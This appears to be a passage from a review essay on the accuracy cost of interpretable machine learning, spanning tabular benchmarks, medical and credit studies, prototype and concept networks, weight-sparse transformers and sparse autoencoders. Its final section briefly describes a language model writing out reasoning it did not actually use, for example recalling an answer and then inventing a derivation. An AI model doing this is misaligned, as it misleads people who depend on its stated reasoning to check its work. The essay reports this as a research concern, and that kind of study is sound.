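The gap has grown quickly because developers have improved both the artificial tables and the networks. The 2025 version of TabPFN, the network that introduced the approach, has a rating of 1246 in the October snapshot, barely above the tuned EBM, while TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5, both released in 2026, have ratings of 1626 and 1859. Part of the rise comes from handling larger tables. The 2025 version accepts at most 10,000 training rows, and on datasets a model can't handle, the leaderboard gives it the score of a default random forest.

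Cheng and colleagues measured the effects of new training data and a new network design separately. Changing only an existing network's artificial training tables raised its regression rating by 228 points, and changing its design as well added another 108. On classification, the new tables added only 12 points and the new design added 64.

A later snapshot, from 16 November 2026, has 109 entries. According to Neuralk-AI, a new version of a network called LimiX-2 leads with about 1998 points, followed by Kumo-Tabular with about 1971.

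One of Neuralk-AI's tests suggests that these networks don't win by finding complicated interactions that no GAM could represent. In the test, the label depends on whether the number of "yes" values among eight yes-or-no inputs is odd or even, and 5% of the labels are flipped. No single input or pair of inputs helps predict the label, so an EBM would have nothing to learn from. Neuralk-AI's two open models reached the best possible accuracy of 95.4%, but Kumo-Tabular reached only 67.4%. Kumo-Tabular still ranks near the top of the leaderboard for real data, so real tables probably seldom require interactions of this kind. If much of its advantage comes from learning efficiently, better-trained interpretable models might recover some of it.

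### Credit and medicine

In credit scoring, many researchers take the trade-off for granted. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) describes lenders as having to choose between logistic regression, which is easy to interpret, and tree ensembles, which predict better. The FICO competition data were evidence against this trade-off. Neuralk-AI reports that its larger open model ranked in the top three on six of TabArena's eight finance datasets and first on two, including a well-known credit dataset. But ranks don't measure how far apart the models are, and on credit data the leading models may perform very similarly.

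Medicine has more direct evidence. A 2019 systematic review by Christodoulou and colleagues collected 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning from 71 studies of clinical prediction. In the 145 comparisons where the study's methods carried a low risk of bias, the two approaches did not differ in AUC on average. In the other 137, machine learning had the higher AUC, by a margin equivalent to raising 0.75 to about 0.81. Much of the apparent advantage of complex models in that literature may therefore come from poor testing, such as evaluating a model on data that had influenced its design.

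The review's result fits what Rudin would expect of noisy medical records, and many of the studies had only about a thousand patients. But the review predates the neural networks that now lead on small datasets, so it is good evidence about the random forests and neural networks of the 2010s and much weaker evidence about what a hospital could achieve today.

### What fixed datasets leave out

Every study so far uses a fixed dataset, so none can measure the gains from repairing data. In Rudin's power-grid project, those gains mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Researchers could measure how much interpretability contributes to such gains by giving two teams the same messy records, restricting one to interpretable models and the other to black boxes, and comparing the final error rates.

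TabArena also splits its data at random into training and test rows, whereas a lender trains on past borrowers and predicts future ones. BeyondArena, a related benchmark with 142 datasets, includes some that are split by time or by group. Linear models do badly there too. In the results that Cheng and colleagues reprint, tuned linear models are 30.1% from the best model, compared with 19.3% for tuned XGBoost and 7.8% for Kumo-Tabular. The tables don't include an EBM, so they don't show how the strongest interpretable model on TabArena performs when the population changes.

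Averages over datasets also hide the effect of noise. On a noisy problem, raising the AUC from 0.70 to 0.71 cuts the error (1 − AUC) by about 3%. On an almost noiseless problem, raising it from 0.990 to 0.995 cuts the error by half. Both datasets count equally in the average distance, so a few clean datasets can make the typical gap look larger than it is. For a lender with noisy data, the relative gap is likely to be smaller than the average in the table.

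How developers train the networks may also matter. Cheng and colleagues discard artificial tables whose inputs can't predict the answers, as does Neuralk-AI. Cheng and colleagues warn that this could make their network worse at noisy problems with a weak signal, which they say describes many real datasets. Sorting TabArena's datasets by noise and comparing the EBM with the leading networks in each group would directly test Rudin's distinction between noisy and non-noisy problems.

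### Do people understand the interpretable models?

All these comparisons assume that an EBM or a logistic regression is easier to understand than a black box. Bell and colleagues tested that assumption on two public-policy tasks in their 2022 paper *It's Just Not That Simple*. They asked people to predict a model's output, identify its most important input, and say how well they felt they understood the model. They found that the black boxes could be as easy to understand as the interpretable models, and suggest this may be because more information about a model confuses people.

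In the user study in *Are logistic models really interpretable*, skilled participants could not reliably use the weights of a small logistic regression to work out what it would predict. The weights add up to a score, which the reader then has to pass through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Replacing that curve with straight-line segments made the model easier to reason about and caused no large loss of AUC on public financial datasets.

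These results weaken the case for using interpretable models to inform ordinary users, but they weaken Rudin's argument less, because she mostly wants experts to be able to check what a model computes. A person can predict a black box's output quite well from an explanation that misdescribes how the model reached it. Bell and colleagues would count this as understanding in their tasks, but an engineer looking for a mistake in the data would not.

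### Models with an adjustable balance

Developers can build models between a GAM and an unrestricted black box by limiting how many inputs each tree in a boosted model can use. If each tree can use only one, the model is a GAM, because all the trees that use age, for example, add up to a single curve for age. Allowing two inputs per tree adds interactions between pairs of inputs, as in an EBM. With five or six, the model can't be plotted. Developers can stop at any limit and measure how much each increase reduces the error.

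Schneider and Thomas automate this kind of search in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*. They score each model on its predictive performance and on three counts: how many inputs it uses, how many of them interact, and how many have an effect that changes direction, such as a risk that falls with age and then rises again. The search returns a range of models that balance performance against these counts differently. A lender could then see how many more defaults it would catch in its own data by allowing one more interaction, and decide whether a loan officer could still explain the result.

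## Experiments with large neural networks

Rudin concedes that large neural networks dominate vision and language tasks, and nobody has written a model short enough to fit on one page that can recognise a bird or finish a paragraph. For images and text, researchers therefore compare an ordinary network with one trained to be easier to understand. Both networks are too large for most people to follow from start to finish.

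A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Its weights are numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects another, and they are fixed once training ends. Its activations are the units' values for a particular input. Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one position in a text to another, and MLP layers process each position separately. A circuit is a part of the network that can do a particular task by itself.

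Language models usually learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Their pretraining loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3, and lower is better. Researchers can measure the cost of interpretability as extra loss for the same computing, or as extra computing for the same loss. A cost that looks tiny on the first measure can be very large on the second.

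### Image networks

The best-known interpretable image network is ProtoPNet, from Rudin's group. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained it to identify 200 species of bird by comparing parts of a photograph with stored parts of training photographs.

1. An ordinary image network divides the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid and produces a list of numbers for each patch.
2. ProtoPNet compares every patch with 2,000 stored prototypes, ten per species, and keeps each prototype's best match. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the match with that species' head scored 3.95 and the match with a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.45.
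3. The last layer multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up to get a total for each species.

Each prototype is a patch of a real training image, so a person can look at it. But the first step is still a black box, so a person can see that the network treats two patches as similar, but not why. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021), which improved the design, reports that some of the matched parts did not look alike in any meaningful way.

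Chen and colleagues describe ProtoPNet's accuracy as comparable to that of the same kind of network without prototypes, but it did worse than a specialised competitor. In the results collected in *Deformable ProtoPNet*, ProtoPNet identified 81.1% of birds in uncropped photographs, while an attention-based network called MA-CNN identified 86.5%. The improved version, whose prototypes can change shape to fit the image, reached 86.4%. It also reached 86.5% on photographs of dogs, compared with 77.3% for ProtoPNet. Much of the original gap was therefore due to ProtoPNet's particular design rather than the use of prototypes.

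These accuracies may be too high, though. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) found that ProtoPNet's code let accuracy on the test images influence training, and that neither ProtoPNet nor the extensions it reviewed kept a separate set of images for tuning. The paper's own prototype network used a separate set and still beat ProtoPNet and several of its successors.

In a concept bottleneck model (Koh et al., 2020), the network first predicts concepts that people have named, then makes its final prediction from those concepts alone. A bird classifier, for example, might predict "hooked beak" and "black wings", and then use them to predict the species. If the second step is a linear model, anyone can read it. However, developers need concept labels for the training images, which are expensive, and the final prediction cannot use any information the concepts leave out. Madsen,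 Ismail and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that later designs relaxed the bottleneck to recover accuracy. Some added a second channel for concepts the network discovers by itself, which lets more information through, but these concepts have no names.

### Transformers with almost all their weights removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a language model readable down to single weights. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. The idea is that a unit with only a few connections cannot spread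 a concept across hundreds of other units, so the network has to keep its concepts separate.

To measure whether this worked, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, or remembering whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they pruned the model to find the smallest set of units that could still do the task with every other unit frozen at its average activation. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which a model would get by always giving the right answer a probability of 86%. They measured interpretability by the average number of connections left in the circuit.

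Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with a similar pretraining loss. Deleting only a task's circuit badly damaged the model's performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes (units, or the channels through which units read and write) and 9 connections:

1. The first MLP layer reads the opening mark. One unit becomes positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. Another becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
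2. Several layers later, an attention unit at the end of the string looks back for the position where the detector is positive.
3. It copies the recorded type from that position to the end of the string.
4. The model uses the copied type to predict the matching closing mark.

This account is complete except that it leaves out what some of the units do in other texts. The units it describes have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them.

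A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Understanding the circuit had let the researchers find a bug, which is the benefit Rudin claims for interpretable models on tabular data.

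#### The cost of zeros

Gao and colleagues also measured a trade-off. When they kept the size of the model fixed and removed more weights, circuits got smaller but pretraining loss got worse. When they made the model larger and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, both improved. So the trade-off holds for a model of a given size, but developers can offset it by building a larger model in which most weights are zero. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

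Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. This is partly because the fastest parts of a modern AI chip multiply solid blocks of numbers, while the nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered. On Nvidia's H100 chip, those parts can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Better software could reduce the computing required, but Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as ordinary ones and are unlikely to match the most capable models.

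The researchers used more computing to bring the interpretable models to the same loss, so their comparison shows no accuracy gap. A bank could afford to run a small model 1,000 times less efficiently, but a company that serves a chatbot to millions of people could not.

The researchers also could not scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Circuit size is only a proxy for how well people can understand a circuit. The researchers explained three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without already knowing the task.

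#### Reading single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether the nonzero weights in these models can be interpreted without reference to a particular task. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. The weight passed the test if, on new text, restoring it only where the rule applied undid at least three-quarters of the damage to the predictions, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most a quarter.

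| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Second sparse model, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model with the same design as the second | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary pretrained model | 0.4% |

In the fairest comparison, between the second and third rows, sparsity raises the share more than sixfold. But about nine in ten of the second model's remaining weights still have no short description that works. Some of these weights may have several functions, which a single rule would not capture.

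Research models in this area were still tiny in late 2026. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) describes a five-layer test model trained on simple children's stories. Its units mostly track grammar, characters' states and storytelling conventions. A model of that size cannot represent abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world.

### Thinning out attention in a finished model

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to start with an ordinary model and simplify only part of it. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) simplified attention, which normally lets each position in a text draw on every earlier one. They continued training existing models with a penalty on the number of these links, and automatically weakened the penalty whenever the loss rose above a target.

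OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, ended up using 0.44% of its attention links. Its original loss was 2.25 and the target was 2.29, so its typical probability for the right token fell from about 10.5% to 10.1%. Draye and colleagues describe this as no loss of performance, which is a slight overstatement. In the sparser models, circuits for simple tasks used up to four times fewer attention units and up to 100 times fewer connections between components.

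This method sacrifices much less for each gain in interpretability than training with zeros from the start, but its total gain is smaller. The MLP layers remain as dense as before, so it is easier for researchers to see where information goes but no easier to see what the model does with it.

### Language models built from prototypes and concepts

Researchers have now applied the ideas behind ProtoPNet and concept bottlenecks to language models with billions of weights. Guide Labs, which builds interpretable models, is involved in the work on both.

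*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the last step of a transformer with a weighted mix of prototypes, plus a remainder for whatever the prototypes miss. In the largest models, at most 32 of 16,384 prototypes are active at a time. Each prototype is close to a group of similar passages in the training text, so a user can trace a prediction to those passages. The study is valuable because it includes ordinary models with the same underlying design and amount of training. The table gives average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests after training on 10 billion tokens. The last column is calculated from the published perplexities, which are another way of expressing loss.

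| Model size and training text | Ordinary | Prototype | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, FineWeb-Edu | 44.2% | 42.9% | 0.09 |
| 350 million, FineWeb-Edu | 46.2% | 44.9% | 0.13 |
| 760 million, FineWeb-Edu | 47.4% | 45.2% | 0.13 |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 48.9% | 49.0% | 0.05 |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron | 49.7% | 47.3% | 0.14 |

The prototype model has a higher loss in every row. The differences in accuracy are small in absolute terms, but guessing would score about 36%, so in the last row the prototype model loses about a sixth of the ordinary model's gain over guessing. The prototype model caught up only after training on 50 billion tokens, five times as many. The fourth row is more encouraging, but it comes from a later run with better settings, and the Nemotron result shows that the gap can persist at 1.6 billion weights.

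Steerling-8B is about five times larger. According to Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model splits its internal state into about 33,000 concepts that people can read, about 100,000 that it learned on its own, and a remainder. The score for each possible token is the exact sum of the separate contributions from these parts. A user can therefore see that a concept such as "genetic alteration methodologies" raised a word's score, and can turn that concept up or down.

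Madsen and colleagues, who built the model, compare it with ordinary models of similar size:

| Model | Average on seven tests |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% |
| **Steerling-8B** | **51.6%** |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% |

The other models used between two and 16 times as much computing, and Steerling-8B's score is about 11% below their average. After further training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a different set of six tests, while five ordinary models averaged about 45%. All of these ordinary models are well behind the best systems of 2026. More importantly, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the concepts and how much to less training, because nobody trained an ordinary 8-billion-weight model on the same data with the same computing.

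Madsen and colleagues did make that comparison with smaller models, and conclude that concepts add a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. The evidence for this is weak. Their fitted curves imply that with unlimited computing the concept models would reach a much lower loss than the ordinary ones, 1.19 compared with 1.86, which is hard to believe. They explain that the list of concepts took up about 89% of the smallest model, which handicapped it and made the later improvement look steeper. This is plausible, but it also makes the curves a poor guide to the penalty at eight billion weights.

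Madsen and colleagues tried training a model without the remainder, so that every prediction had to go through the concepts, but the model lost so much capability that they put it back. In the finished base model, concepts account for about 88% of the contributions to token scores, a figure that includes the discovered concepts, which nobody has named. The concepts explain only the last step of a prediction, because an ordinary transformer still determines which concepts are active.

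#### Do the concepts help anyone fix mistakes?

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Steerling-8B on medical triage, where the model has to spot patients who need urgent care. In cases written by a doctor, the model missed 85 of 132 hazards. Adjusting the concepts most closely linked to each type of hazard corrected 17 of the misses but made 25 of the 47 correct answers wrong. Adjusting concepts at random did about equally well.

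Basu and colleagues also tried several methods on an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The best one added a single direction, calculated from the model's activations on cases it had got right and wrong. It corrected 19 of 79 misses but made 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. The experiment covered only one task, and Steerling-8B had not been trained to follow instructions, so the results don't show that concepts are useless. But a developer who accepts a less capable model to be able to correct its mistakes would want better evidence that the corrections work.

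### Studying an ordinary network afterwards

Most researchers who study large language models use post-hoc methods, so any loss of accuracy is in the explanation and not in the model.

The sparse autoencoder, a common interpretability tool, is a second, smaller network that describes the activations from one layer as a combination of features, only a few of which should be active at once. A feature might respond to French text or to mentions of bridges. The autoencoder then approximately rebuilds the original activations from the active features. Allowing fewer active features makes the description simpler but the rebuilt activations less accurate.

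To measure what the account misses, researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the model and let it continue. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's loss is 2.0, that it rises to 8.0 if they delete the layer's activations, and to 2.2 if they use the rebuilt ones. The autoencoder has recovered

$$\frac{8.0 - 2.2}{8.0 - 2.0} \approx 97\%$$

of the loss. That sounds nearly perfect, but the missing 0.2 is more than the gap that Ley and colleagues needed five times the training text to close. The same thing happened with a real model in 2024, when OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao put the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features back into GPT-4. The loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's computing, as they reported in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Larger autoencoders do better, but they also give people more features to read.

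Even a faithful reconstruction would not explain how the features produce an answer. Gao and colleagues note that one earlier attempt to build circuits from such features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections. In the triage study, Basu and colleagues found 3,695 features associated with hazards in Qwen, but turning up the top 20 changed none of its answers. However, their autoencoder was poor. They trained it on only about 63,000 tokens, and it used an average of 1,455 features at once, far too many for anyone to read.

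Sparse models might also help explain ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with maps that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and used the maps to apply the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect, and they call the results preliminary.

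### Written reasoning

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and this seems to reverse the trade-off, because the readable steps can make the answer more accurate. The model reads its own text as it writes, so it can solve part of a problem and use the result later. But the text isn't a complete record of the computation, since the network still does a lot of computation to produce each token. Madsen and colleagues warn that the text may give a plausible reason that has no connection to how the model reached its answer. For example, a model could recall the answer to an exam question from its training data, then write a derivation it didn't use to find the answer. Researchers can check for this by changing a step in the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes too, but a reader who sees only the text can't tell whether the model relied on it.
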